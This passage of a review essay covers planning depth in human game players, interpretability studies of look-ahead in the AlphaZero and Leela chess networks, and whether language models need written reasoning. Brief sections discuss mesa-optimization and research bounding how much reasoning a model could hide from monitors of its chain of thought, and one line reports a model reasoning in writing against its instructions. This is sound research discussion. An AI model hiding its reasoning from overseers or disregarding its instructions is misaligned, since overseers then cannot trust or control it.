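That explanation is possible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the result, and it is odd that people would notice less when they have more time. The result makes it harder to treat planning depth as a measure of skill. It also differs from most of the chess studies, in which extra time improved play.

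### How much weight the depth figures can bear

"Expertise" in this study means about a hundred games or five sessions of practice. De Groot's weakest players had far more experience. The findings fit Charness's suggestion that depth grows with skill and then levels off, but nobody in the experiment played long enough to show whether it levels off.

The absolute depth estimates also need caution, because the model fits people best with a depth of four to six plies, more than the players themselves reported. Van Opheusden and colleagues explain that noise builds up along each line, so the later moves are only loosely planned. The model also stops searching at random, often after its choice is settled, while people seem to stop more sensibly. With a better stopping rule, the estimated depth falls, though it still increases with practice.

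A harder problem is that learned patterns could be mistaken for deeper planning. Suppose a player learns that a certain arrangement of pieces allows two threats at once, which wins in three plies. The player can then choose the winning move on sight. If the model's heuristic lacks this pattern, the model can explain the move only by searching three plies ahead, so it may overestimate how far the player planned. The researchers found that their method could distinguish depth from the weights of features already in the model, and that the effect of practice remained in alternative versions of the model. They acknowledge that they can't rule out features they haven't thought of.

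Recordings of brain activity may eventually help measure how far people plan, because they can reveal steps that people's choices don't. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe studies that detected sequences of imagined states in people, some with 40 to 200 milliseconds between steps and others with about 800 milliseconds per step. The slower sequences are probably closer to what planning feels like. Both kinds are faster than the pace Gobet assumes for chess in his SEARCH model, but the tasks in these studies are much simpler. It is still unclear whether the fast and slow sequences serve different functions.

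Van Opheusden and colleagues link deeper search to pattern recognition rather than treating the two as alternatives. They showed board positions for ten seconds to 19 people from the learning experiment and 19 newcomers, then asked them to rebuild the positions. The experienced players better reproduced the features that the model uses to evaluate a board. The researchers suggest that people who see these features more clearly can evaluate more positions in the same time, and so search deeper. This is close to what Gobet and Simon had told Holding in 1998.

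In *Searching for answers*, a comment on the study, Gobet and Waters (2023) accept that players searched more deeply as they improved, but note that the game is relatively simple. Accepting this required little change in Gobet's position, since depth had increased with skill in both his own model and his Swiss data.

### The first game and the first two years

If practice deepens search, people who have never played a game should search very little. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, tested this with 121 variants of tic-tac-toe, nearly all new to the participants. The games had different board sizes and rules. In one, for example, a player who gets three in a row loses.

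In the main test of play, 302 people each played a single round of several games against another newcomer. The researchers compared three models of how the players chose their moves. The first looks one step ahead and scores each move by how much it advances the player's own line or blocks the opponent's. The second, based on the four-in-a-row work, searches about five steps ahead and uses a more refined heuristic. The third moves at random.

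The one-step model predicted the 9,892 moves best. On a typical move, it assigned about 1.7 times as much probability as the deeper model did to the move the person played. It also best described most individual players, accounting for more than half of the moves of 243 of the 302. It did less well in games where completing a line loses. It also did less well towards the end of games, where models that searched deeper caught up, because looking ahead is easier with fewer empty squares left.

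The two main models differ in both their heuristics and their depth, so the comparison of moves doesn't isolate depth. Another experiment by Collins and colleagues comes closer to isolating it. They asked 238 people to judge how a game was likely to turn out before playing it. When the researchers gave the one-step model a deeper search and changed nothing else, its predictions fitted these judgments less well. The best explanation was that people imagined about six complete games, with each imagined player thinking only one step ahead. This kind of simulation looks far ahead but hardly branches, much like a fire commander's mental simulation.

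Novelty alone is evidently not enough to make people look far ahead, which qualifies the argument that they deliberate most about problems they haven't met before. These newcomers knew all the rules of a game that was new to them and still looked barely one move ahead. The volunteers who received no explanation of the two-step task likewise started by repeating whatever choices had been rewarded. The games mattered little to the players, though, and someone with more at stake might have thought harder.

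A study of chess beginners suggests that the relevant knowledge starts to build up early. Petrova (2026), in *The cognitive difference between amateur and expert chess players*, reports that Isidoro Astudillo-Sandoval and colleagues tested 51 Mexican university students with 6 to 24 months of basic training. The students took the same kind of recall test as Chase and Simon's players and did better on real positions than on random ones. Their recall of real positions accounted for 35% of the differences in their estimated ratings. Scores on the Tower of Hanoi, a general planning puzzle, did not predict ratings.

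The study shows that chess patterns already matter within two years of starting, long before anyone has stored tens of thousands of them. It doesn't rule out that beginners calculate, or that calculation helps them, because it never measured how far the students looked ahead in chess. Moving discs between pegs is a poor substitute for that, and the ratings came from ten chess puzzles, not from games.

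### Deciding when to think

A player also has to decide which positions to search at length. Russek and colleagues studied this choice in 12.5 million online games from Lichess, as summarized by Kuperwajs and colleagues. For each position, they used Stockfish to estimate how much a player would gain by choosing a move after a deep search instead of a shallow one. The gain is zero if both searches recommend the same recapture, for example, and two pawns if the deep search finds a move worth two pawns more.

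Players spent more time on positions where Stockfish gained more from a deep search, and this tendency was stronger among better players. The study doesn't show how deeply anyone searched, and a person may not be able to achieve the same gain as Stockfish. But it identifies a skill that counts of plies don't measure, which is deciding where to spend time. To do this well, a player must sense that a position is worth analyzing before analyzing it, and that sense presumably comes from experience with similar positions.

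Researchers have also used large collections of online games to train networks to predict human moves. The best-known is Maia, a version of AlphaZero that is trained on games between people and designed to play like them, mistakes included, at a range of skill levels. Such a network can show what players of a given strength tend to do without showing how they choose their moves. It can predict a move that a person found after five minutes of calculation without calculating for that long, or even using the same kind of process.

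In four-in-a-row, researchers have used this kind of network to improve a cognitive model of how people play. They trained a network to predict people's moves and looked for positions where it did better than the cognitive model. Those positions suggested habits that the cognitive model lacked, including a simple preference for certain opening moves and a different way of handling the endgame. There is still no comparable cognitive model for chess.

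## What a chess network computes before choosing a move, 2022–2026

Researchers can record every number in a network's forward pass, change any of them and run the pass again, which nobody can do with a grandmaster's brain. Working out what the numbers represent is the hard part.

### Human chess ideas inside AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that chess players already have names for. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so it could have learned to describe positions in ways that no person would recognize. The researchers took positions from 100,000 human games and scored each one for concepts such as king safety or whether the opponent threatens mate in one. They then trained probes, which are simple formulas that try to recover a concept's score from the numbers in one layer of the network:

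score ≈ w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b.

The z's are the layer's numbers, and training the probe sets the w's and b. A formula this simple can't work out much about chess by itself, so if it succeeds, the network has probably already computed most of the answer.

The probes recovered many human concepts, at least in part, and were far more accurate on the trained network than on the same network before training. For most concepts, accuracy rose through about the first ten of the 20 layers and then leveled off. Accuracy for mate threats, which can only be seen by looking at least one move ahead, kept rising through the whole network.

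The probes' mistakes also hint at look-ahead. McGrath and colleagues examined the 12 positions where a probe for Stockfish's evaluation overrated White most, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange. They suggest that AlphaZero's search sometimes stops halfway through an exchange, so the network has to allow for the recapture, whereas Stockfish has separate code that plays exchanges out. The network apparently solves the problem Shannon described, that counting material is misleading in the middle of a queen trade. Twelve positions are too few to establish this.

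A probe can also find information that the network doesn't use. Probes could read one of Stockfish's concepts, the imbalance between the two sides' pieces, from AlphaZero's early layers, but it contributed almost nothing to AlphaZero's evaluations. AlphaZero's opening choices also developed differently from those of humans, despite the similar concepts. In the earliest recorded games, human players overwhelmingly preferred one first move, and their choices broadened over five centuries, while AlphaZero began by trying every first move and narrowed its choices. In a famous opening where experts consider two replies about equally good, some training runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and others gave almost as much to the other.

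### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for concepts that people don't have. They compared the line that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it had rejected, and looked for a direction v in the network's internal numbers that satisfied

v · z(preferred line) ≥ v · z(rejected line)

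at every step. Such a direction stands for something that the preferred plan has more of, whether or not anyone has a name for it.

Most of the directions were useless, so the researchers filtered them. They kept a direction only if it represented a concept that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero lacked but could learn from examples. This test removed 97.6% of the directions. They then dropped 27.1% of the remaining directions because patterns from human games described them as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games did.

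Four grandmasters, all of whom held or had held a world championship title, took part in the test. Each first solved puzzles for three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
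|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. The paper reports individual gains of 6 to 42 percentage points, although the smallest gain calculated from the counts is 9 points. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

This is encouraging but limited evidence that the grandmasters learned the specific concepts. No comparison group studied unrelated AlphaZero games, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may just have become more willing to consider strange moves. One concept involved giving up a queen for a knight and a bishop to gain a long-term advantage, and a grandmaster called one of the ideas "not natural". After seeing several such solutions, a player might well look for another.

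The grandmasters learned from a few examples without any stated rule, which fits the pattern theory of expertise. But the researchers found the concepts by running AlphaZero's tree search, so the study doesn't show what the network can do in a single pass.

### Three ways to look for a future move

Jenner and colleagues studied a single forward pass of Leela's policy network. They did not expect the network to look ahead in every position, so they chose positions where looking ahead would be most useful. They began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning first move and a known best line of at least three plies. They discarded every puzzle that a weaker Leela network could solve, because recognizing a simple pattern might be enough to solve them. They also discarded the puzzles that the stronger network got wrong, since it might not represent the right line at all. This left 22,500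 puzzles, or 2.5%.

In one position, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn has to take it, and a white rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. If the network looks ahead, something inside it should represent the rook's move before the knight has moved. Leela's network stores a separate list of 768 numbers for each square of the board, so the researchers guessed that the list for h4 would contain this information.

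Their first method, activation patching, copies numbers from one forward pass into another. The researchers slightly altered each puzzle so that a different move was best, choosing alterations that affected the strong network much more than the weak one. In the example, they altered h6, where a piece would block the rook's check. They then ran the network on the original position but replaced the numbers for one square in one layer with those from the altered position. If the winning move lost much of its probability, the original numbers for that square had carried information the network needed.

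The loss was measured in log odds, so a drop of d multiplies the odds of the winning move by e⁻ᵈ. In layer 10, replacing the numbers on the landing square of the third ply (h4 in the example) caused an average drop of 1.88, which would turn even odds into about 0.15 to 1, or a probability of 13%. The altered square and the landing square of the first move also mattered, as expected from the network's design. The most important of the other 61 squares in each puzzle averaged a drop of only 0.55, which would lower a probability of 50% to 37%.

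The second method, ablation, sets chosen numbers to zero. Each layer of the network has 24 attention heads, and each head has a table of 64 × 64 weights that determine how much information each square receives from every other square. One head in layer 12 often carried information from the landing square of the third ply to that of the first. Jenner and colleagues set the weight for that connection to zero, one of about 1.5 million such weights in the network. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the winning move by at least 1.5, enough to reduce its probability from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights in the same head did much less damage.

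Other heads follow the way pieces move. The researchers found 22 that connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In puzzles with more than three plies, they took the heads for the piece that would land on the third ply's destination square and blocked them from carrying information out of that square. The log odds of the top move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. A rook's lines from h4 would probably matter much less to a network that evaluated only the present board, where the rook stands on a different square.

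The third method was a probe. It scores each square y as a possible landing square for the third ply by comparing its numbers with those of the first move's landing square t:

score(y) = (U h(y)) · (V h(t)) + c.

Here h is a square's list of numbers, and the probe learns U, V and c. After layer 12, the probe scored the correct square highest in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe trained on a network with random weights. This result shows only that the information is present, but the other two experiments show that the network uses information on that square to choose its move.

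### Look-ahead, search and long patterns

The experiments follow only one line of play, so they don't show that the network builds a search tree. In the AXRP interview, Jenner told Filan that the team would ideally have found a clear tree but had to settle for something broader. Their results fit a network that works back from a desirable checkmate to the move that prepares it, but they also fit one that computes what could follow each candidate move.

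The opponent's reply also matters surprisingly little, given that minimax depends on it. Replacing the numbers on the square the opponent's piece moves to had no comparable effect. This may be because these puzzles mostly have obvious replies, or because disrupting the network's representation of the opponent's best reply doesn't lower its rating of White's first move.

The strongest objection came from a chess player commenting on the online post about the study by Jenner and colleagues. The network might have learned patterns that span several moves, such as that the knight sacrifice tends to work when the king is in the corner and a rook can reach the open file, but fails when a black piece guards h4. Applying this pattern also requires information about h4, so damaging that information would spoil the choice even if the network never calculated the line move by move. The commenter said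 they would play this sacrifice instantly in a blitz game after checking only those conditions, and described real calculation as different and more effortful.

Jenner replied that the two explanations lie on a continuum. A rule might apply to one arrangement of pieces, to its mirror image as well, to any rook mate on that file, or to any rook mate at all, and at some point it is broad enough to be a general method. He placed Leela somewhere in the middle, partly because the same attention heads work across many kinds of position. The commenter was unconvinced and proposed a test, which nobody in the discussion ran. It would train a network to choose moves and to announce forced mates, but leave one type of mate out of the training for announcements only. A network that follows its own moves to the end should still announce that mate, while one that matches patterns should not.

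The objection limits what the experiments show but doesn't fully account for their results. If the network is recognizing patterns, at least some of those patterns include future moves, so it is doing more than the phrase "quick judgement" suggests. Estimates of how far ahead people plan in four-in-a-row are ambiguous in the same way.

It is unclear how often Leela uses look-ahead in a normal game. The effects were large where they appeared, but some of the selected puzzles showed none. Jenner reported that the mechanisms seem much less common in random positions, and much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions. He guessed that some look-ahead always happens but often makes no difference because heuristics already determine the move.

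### Longer lines and second options

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied the same methods to longer puzzles, including 2,200 that last seven plies. The paper describes the network as looking "up to seven moves ahead", but it counts plies, starting with the move about to be played, so the seventh is the player's own fourth move. Probes could detect that move's landing square better than chance, though with low accuracy, and Cruz thinks the seventh ply is close to the network's limit. The evidence is firmer for the fifth ply, because disturbing its landing square made the winning move noticeably less likely in most groups of five-ply puzzles.

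The results varied greatly with the type of puzzle. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the line ended in checkmate, and a different head in the same layer mattered more when it didn't. A capture on the square where a piece had just landed, followed by a move somewhere else, seemed to trigger the first head. It responded to this sequence whether it came at the start of the line or two plies later. So the network reuses some components at different points in the line, but they are specialized in a way that a textbook search procedure is not.

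Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two good lines to which the network gave about equal probability. Disturbing the third ply of one line often made the first move of the other more likely, as one would expect if the prospects of each line affect the choice between them. In an unpublished trial that Jenner described to Filan, the team took a few positions with two ways to start a mating attack. Interfering with one left the network's evaluation high, but interfering with both made it fall sharply, as if either were enough to win.

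These are the best signs so far of something like search in Leela's network. But two options are very few, and because the probabilities of all moves must add up to one, weakening any move strengthens the others to some extent. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* broke a newer Leela network into simpler components and found that the calculations behind different candidate moves run largely in parallel. A network could score several lines this way without branching from one into another. Cruz concedes that the experiments don't show whether the network is really planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

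### A move from every layer

Sandmann and colleagues asked whether the network that Jenner's team had studied plays the right line after finding it. They adapted the logit lens, which shows what move the network would choose if it stopped at an earlier layer. They switched off everything the later layers would add and passed the unfinished result to the policy output. They then ran a tournament between versions of the network stopped at each of its 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14.

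| Where the move comes from | Elo |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14, the normal output | 2268 |

Playing strength barely changes between layers 5 and 11 and then more than doubles. In the patching experiments, the landing square of the third ply matters most in those middle layers. The rise begins at layer 12, where an attention head carries information from that square to the first move. This timing suggests that the head causes the rise, but nobody has shown that it does. The middle layers may also contain more chess knowledge than their low ratings suggest, because the policy output learned to read the last layer and may miss knowledge that earlier layers represent differently.

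The network's top-ranked move can change several times from layer to layer. In one puzzle with a mate in two, it first ranked queen moves highest, then greedy captures, then checks, then a quiet rook move, and only at the end the knight sacrifice that wins. The ranking of moves in the middle layers barely correlates with the final ranking. This looks more like a series of crude rules giving way to better ones, with the results of look-ahead arriving late, than like a first impression that gradually becomes more confident.

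### Forgotten puzzles

An intermediate layer of the network sometimes solves a puzzle that the final output gets wrong. Sandmann and colleagues call such puzzles "forgotten". In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, 57% of the forgotten ones involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of those the network solved.

They also collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles by applying Jenner's filters for difficulty and requiring that the network play the rest of the line correctly once given the first move. Of these, 87.3% involved a sacrifice. That figure partly reflects the filters, which favor sacrifices even among puzzles that the network solves, so the comparison of 57% with 26% is fairer. The winning moves were mostly checks or captures, and in 68.3% of cases the network chose a quiet move instead. Nearly half of the lines ended in checkmate.

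To test whether the middle layers had found the winning moves by chance, the researchers repeated the three look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The results were similar, with somewhat smaller effects. Future moves still influenced the probability of the winning move, and a probe could identify the third ply with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. The look-ahead still worked on the forgotten puzzles, but later computation changed the network's choice of move.

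The researchers suspected that the network had learned to prefer safety. They used Stockfish's hand-written formulas to score how each legal move would change features such as king safety and each side's threats, then averaged these changes, weighting them by each layer's move probabilities. Early and middle layers favored attack. Later layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

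To test whether this preference caused the errors, the researchers used ordinary positions to find a change to a layer's numbers that would make the final choice depend less on the opponent's threats. They then applied that change to layer 13 during new forward passes. With the change, the network solved 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. Its success rate on the general set rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. Random changes of the same size helped much less.

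This is good evidence that caution contributes to the failures. It is weaker evidence that steering just uncovers a solution the network had already found, because the same change also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. Bolder play will help with sacrifices in general, and puzzles contain far more winning sacrifices than games do.

The last layer adds almost 600 Elo points and helps Leela's tree search on the puzzles that the network gets right, so it is not a defect. Miłosz and colleagues found the same trade-off in a newer Leela network, which ranked the winning move second in 71% of its failures. When they trained the network only on puzzles, it solved more of them but lost about 260 Elo points in playing strength. Further training on games that it played against itself without search raised its success at mates in four from 77% to 81% with no loss of strength.

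Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles and found that, on average, 93.1% of its visits went to the winning move. If such positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play the sacrifice rather than reject it. They were probably too rare, so a tendency that suits ordinary games carried over to them.

### Misled experts and misled networks

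Leela's lapses resemble the Einstellung effect, in which strong players miss a short checkmate because a familiar longer one comes to mind. In both cases the ability is there, but something that usually helps interferes with it.

Leela's network, though, finds the solution first and then drops it, whereas a player sees the familiar mate first and never finds the other one. The familiar mate was also a specific pattern that won, while the network's later choice reflects a general preference for safe moves and often no longer wins. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* reports an extreme case in a newer Leela network. In a position where the queen could give checkmate at once, the network gave the mate 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%, apparently because it overweighted the defensive role of a pawn near its own king.

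A closer human parallel is Max Euwe, who noticed the winning rook capture after five seconds but needed more time to trust it. Leela's policy network has no extra time within a single forward pass. Its value output can be used to correct such mistakes. Sandmann and colleagues gave the network the positions reached by the solution and by the move it had chosen, and in 97% of forgotten puzzles the value output rated the solution higher. But a program has to run extra forward passes to make this comparison. With enough tree search, the full Leela program recovers the forgotten solutions.

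### How the grandmaster predictions fared

The 2022 post that used the example of the one-second grandmaster predicted that networks would contain fragments of search but no well-organized tree search. This was a good forecast for Leela, whose look-ahead is short and depends on the type of position. The network also has strong general preferences that can override the look-ahead.

The post was only about half right in predicting that a chess network would not apply one procedure repeatedly. The same attention head can handle the third ply in one puzzle and the fifth in another, which is more general than a set of unrelated tricks. But the head runs only once per pass, so it doesn't repeat a step as a search program does.

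The grandmaster comparison is misleading if it implies that a single pass contains no look-ahead worth worrying about. In hard tactical positions, blocking information about a move two plies away can make the network's top move unlikely. Hubinger and colleagues had suggested that a network would be less likely to search internally if programmers supplied a tree search. Leela had one, but its network learned to look ahead anyway, perhaps because it was trained to match the results of a search. They also suggested that a plain network trained by trial and error might need an internal tree search to play chess well. That remains open, since Leela's network learned from search records and nobody has found a tree search inside it.

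No one has shown that the network, Leela, is a mesa-optimizer. In a post on his and his colleagues' study, Jenner considered it quite unlikely that Leela contains an explicit goal that could be swapped for another. He added that their results could not distinguish a network whose goal is to win from one whose goal is merely correlated with winning.

Experiments on a network that only plays chess can't settle the predictions about the knapsack problem or about whether a language model would use the same circuits for chess and Go.

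## Language models with and without written reasoning, 2022–2026

Leela's network has to choose a move in one forward pass, but a language model gets another pass for every token (a word or part of a word) it writes. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues showed that language models solve more multi-step problems if they write out the steps before answering. From 2024 onwards, companies trained models specifically to do this, and the reasoning can be thousands of tokens long.

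Researchers compared direct answers and written chains of thought to the two systems of dual-process psychology. A direct answer is fast and draws on associations from training, like System 1. A chain of thought is slower, takes more computation and goes through steps, like System 2. Zhong-Zhi Li and colleagues used the comparison in the title of their 2025 survey, *From System 1 to System 2*.

Written reasoning fits Evans and Stanovich's narrow definition of Type 2 processes better than the popular one. They defined these processes by their need for working memory, and written text gives a model something similar, because later passes can use the intermediate results of earlier ones. But the model has no second mechanism for this, since the same weights produce a direct answer and every token of a chain of thought. In this respect, a chain of thought is more like chess calculation as Chase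 and Simon described it, in which recognition supplies every step.

The labels are misleading if people take them to mean that a model does no calculation when it answers directly, or that the steps it writes determine its answer.

### What fits into a direct answer

*Ceiling of a Task* (September 2026) proves mathematical limits on what a transformer can do without the content of its chain of thought, however developers train it. A layer can do many calculations at once, but when each step needs the result of the previous one, a long enough calculation needs more layers than the network has. The network can then continue only by writing a token and reading it back.

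The researchers tested this with a problem resembling a shell game, in which a model is given a long list of swaps among five cups and has to work out where each cup ends up. Small transformers trained on such problems were always right when they wrote a chain of thought, however long the list, but did no better than chance when the researchers erased the chain. Networks that worked without a chain failed once the list was too long for their number of layers. Without their chain, publicly available reasoning models given the same problem in words also did no better than the baseline.

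In March 2026, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah published *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. (Shah had earlier argued that training would select against search.) They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest calculation a network can do without readable intermediate steps. They calculated upper limits for Google's Gemma 3 models and wrote a program that does so for any network. Its results suggest that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, probably have less opaque depth than models that use them all. Safety researchers can use an upper limit to judge how much reasoning could stay hidden, but a given network may do much less.

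These bounds concern the number of dependent steps, which differs from how hard a person finds the problem. *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) tested models on easy mathematics problems that they had to answer immediately, with no written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5, then a new model from Anthropic, succeeded about half the time on problems that would take a typical entrant in a selective American school contest 3.5 minutes. The human solving time of problems that models could answer at this success rate had been doubling every nine months.

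Opus 4.5 estimated the human times without any contestants being timed, and ryan_greenblatt notes that real human data would be better. The figure is from December 2025 and would have more than doubled by the end of 2026 if the trend continued. In earlier tests, models did better without writing any reasoning when the prompt repeated the problem several times. Repetition gives the network more text on which to calculate in parallel, but it doesn't add layers.

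When a language model answers correctly without written reasoning, the answer doesn't show whether the model recognized the solution or worked through some of the steps internally. The same uncertainty applies to a grandmaster who has one second to move.

### When the answer appears

In February 2026, Xu, Yu and colleagues investigated whether a model already has the answer when it starts to write (*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*). Using probes similar to those used on chess networks, they tried to predict the final answer from the model's internal numbers at each point in its reasoning. They used 12 kinds of task and two models, the 32-billion-weight Qwen3 and a smaller Qwen model that they had trained on the tasks.

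One task was to determine whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. Direct answers were close to chance. When the smaller model counted in writing, the probe's probability for the correct answer stayed around 50% until the last digit, then rose above 90%. Another task was to determine whether two points on a network of arrows lie on the same loop. The answer appeared only after the model had written out a complete path or loop.

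On simpler questions, by contrast, the probes could often roughly indicate the answer from the first few tokens. Xu and colleagues attribute this to pattern matching rather than a precise plan. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, but in the counting task the poor direct answers also suggest that it is.

The System 2 label therefore covers two different uses of written reasoning. On an easy question, the model may already lean towards an answer and use the text to check or justify it. In the counting task, the model has no useful initial answer and works one out in the text. A chess master choosing a move is usually between these cases, with a good first idea that calculation may still overturn.

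Xu and colleagues also used these signals to decide when Qwen3 could skip its reasoning. It could answer directly on up to 16.2% of problems with almost no loss of accuracy. Good chess players similarly save time on obvious moves, but they decide for themselves when to do so, whereas the researchers supplied the rule for Qwen3.

### Familiar, near-familiar and random chess positions

If direct answers depend on familiar patterns, they should get worse as problems become less familiar, and written reasoning should matter more. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested this with 500 familiar, 500 near-familiar and 500 random chess positions. The familiar positions come from standard openings, and each appears at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. For the near-familiar ones, the researchers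 played ten random legal moves for each side from the starting position and discarded any resulting position that was in the database. For the random ones, they placed both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on the board at random, subject to a few legality rules.

Each model received the position as a line of letters and numbers and had to name the best move. Stockfish then evaluated the position before and after that move, in hundredths of a pawn, or centipawns:

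loss = min(max(0, value before − value after), 1,000).

The best move has a loss of 0. In one familiar opening position, the usual modern reply had a loss of 13 centipawns and an older alternative had a loss of 43. An illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000, the maximum.

| Model and release date | Familiar | Near-familiar | Random | Illegal moves in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (March 2023) | 648 | 893 | 989 | 95.8% |
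| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 175 | 514 | 849 | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning (August 2025) | 56 | 441 | 838 | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning (December 2025) | 14 | 207 | 729 | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended reasoning (February 2026) | 35 | 434 | 830 | 72.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning (August 2025) | 9 | 70 | 287 | 12.4% |

The first three columns of figures give the average loss. The GPT rows use a different move notation and a shallower Stockfish search than the other rows, so small differences between companies mean little. Every model did worse as the positions became less familiar. In random positions, even the legal moves made by the GPT models with little or no reasoning were no better than legal moves chosen at random.

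Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their best evidence that the models fail to generalize, because the rules are the same in every position. This evidence is weaker because the player to move was in check, and so had to get out of it, in 54% of the random positions but only 0.4% of the familiar ones. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves in 21.9% of the random positions where it was in check and only about 1% of the others, so its remaining errors came almost entirely from breaking one rule that rarely matters in openings. But check doesn't explain the whole pattern, since GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves in positions without check still rose from 32.7% in near-familiar positions to 51.7% in random ones.

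Claude's result also needs adjusting because, in 200 of the 500 random positions, it began to reason in writing despite instructions not to and reached the limit on answer length. Without these cut-off answers, its rate of illegal moves was 54.3%, still far above the 2.2% in familiar positions.

### What reasoning added in chess

Moderate reasoning reduced GPT-5's average loss by 77% in familiar positions, 85% in near-familiar ones and 65% in random ones. The model also wrote more as positions became less familiar, averaging about 3,400, 11,800 and 17,000 tokens respectively. A person would probably also think longest about the random positions, so in this respect the model fits the human comparison.

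Pleiss and colleagues nevertheless conclude that current chains of thought mainly amplify memorized knowledge. Each thousand tokens of reasoning brought a much smaller relative improvement in random positions than in familiar ones. Without reasoning, the average loss was about 16 times as high in random positions as in familiar ones, and with reasoning it was 25 times as high.

This conclusion seems too strong. A ratio grows easily when its denominator is close to zero, and GPT-5 with reasoning already had a small average loss in familiar positions. Leela searched for two seconds per move and made no illegal moves, yet its average loss also varied widely, from 4 in its best set of positions to 54 in its worst, a ratio of almost 14. In random positions, reasoning raised GPT-5's share of legal moves from 35% to 88% and reduced the average loss on legal moves from 537 to 186. Those averages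 cover different positions, but better recall alone seems unlikely to explain so large an improvement on boards that resemble almost nothing in the training data.

The design resembles Chase and Simon's experiment with random boards, but they tested how well players remembered a position, while this test measures the quality of a move chosen with the position available throughout. A master who remembers little of a random board might still calculate well on it.

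No one has tested people on these 1,500 positions. Pleiss and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Eyal Reingold and Heather Sheridan asked experts and novices to detect double checks. When letters replaced the usual chess symbols, players slowed down but still made errors less than 1% of the time. This is only indirect evidence, because the experiment changed the notation and not the kind of position. A person reading a random position from a line of text, without a board, would be playing almost blindfold and would probably suggest some illegal moves too.

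### Calculated answers without the calculation

Training can also teach a model to directly give answers that a slower process worked out, as Expert Iteration did for Hex. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, describes training on a chess engine's best moves as compiling the engine's judgement into a model's weights. To test the limits of this approach, Tang trained KinGPT, a tiny language model with 25 million weights, only on positions paired with their best moves. KinGPT writes no reasoning.

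In May 2026 Tang compared KinGPT with larger models on 300 puzzles (600 positions in all) that require checkmate in one, two or three moves. ChessGPT is a version of the general model RedPajama that other researchers had trained further on chess games, puzzles and websites.

| Model | Number of weights | Correct moves | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| KinGPT, trained on puzzles and games | 25 million | 84.6% | 99.5% |
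| KinGPT, trained on games only | 25 million | 2.2% | 28.3% |
| ChessGPT | 3 billion | 27.9% | 83.7% |
| RedPajama | 3 billion | 1.2% | 19.3% |

KinGPT, which answers directly, also found the first move more often than C1-4B, a chess model with 4 billion weights that writes a short explanation before it answers. KinGPT scored 70.3% and C1-4B 53.6% on the same 20 types of puzzle, though not the same individual puzzles. C1-4B used an average of 178 tokens and KinGPT 10.

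These abilities also proved brittle in other tests. ChessGPT's developers had reported that its accuracy rose from 26.5% to 71.4% when the prompt said how many moves away checkmate was. On the new puzzles, Tang found a rise from 27.9% to only 30.5%, which could be due to chance. The same hint would not make a person forget the rules of chess, but it reduced the share of RedPajama's moves that were legal from 19.3% to 3.1%. It raised a similar model's share from 5.5% to 20%.

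Tang concludes that pattern matching largely explains the high puzzle scores of chess-trained language models. The comparison shows that a good score isn't evidence of broad chess understanding, since KinGPT can only choose moves. It doesn't show how KinGPT chooses them, because a network that outputs moves directly may still look ahead internally, as Leela's seems to. The failure of the games-only version also doesn't show that games are less useful for training than puzzles, because that version had about 55,000 training positions and the puzzle version had over 13 million.

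Tang also added a checker that rejected bad moves, listed the legal alternatives and gave the model up to ten attempts in total. RedPajama's accuracy rose from 1.2% to 21.2%. The checker probably accounts for most of this gain. On a board with 30 legal moves and one winning move, a player who picked a different move from the list each time would have about a 30% chance of finding the winning move in nine further tries.

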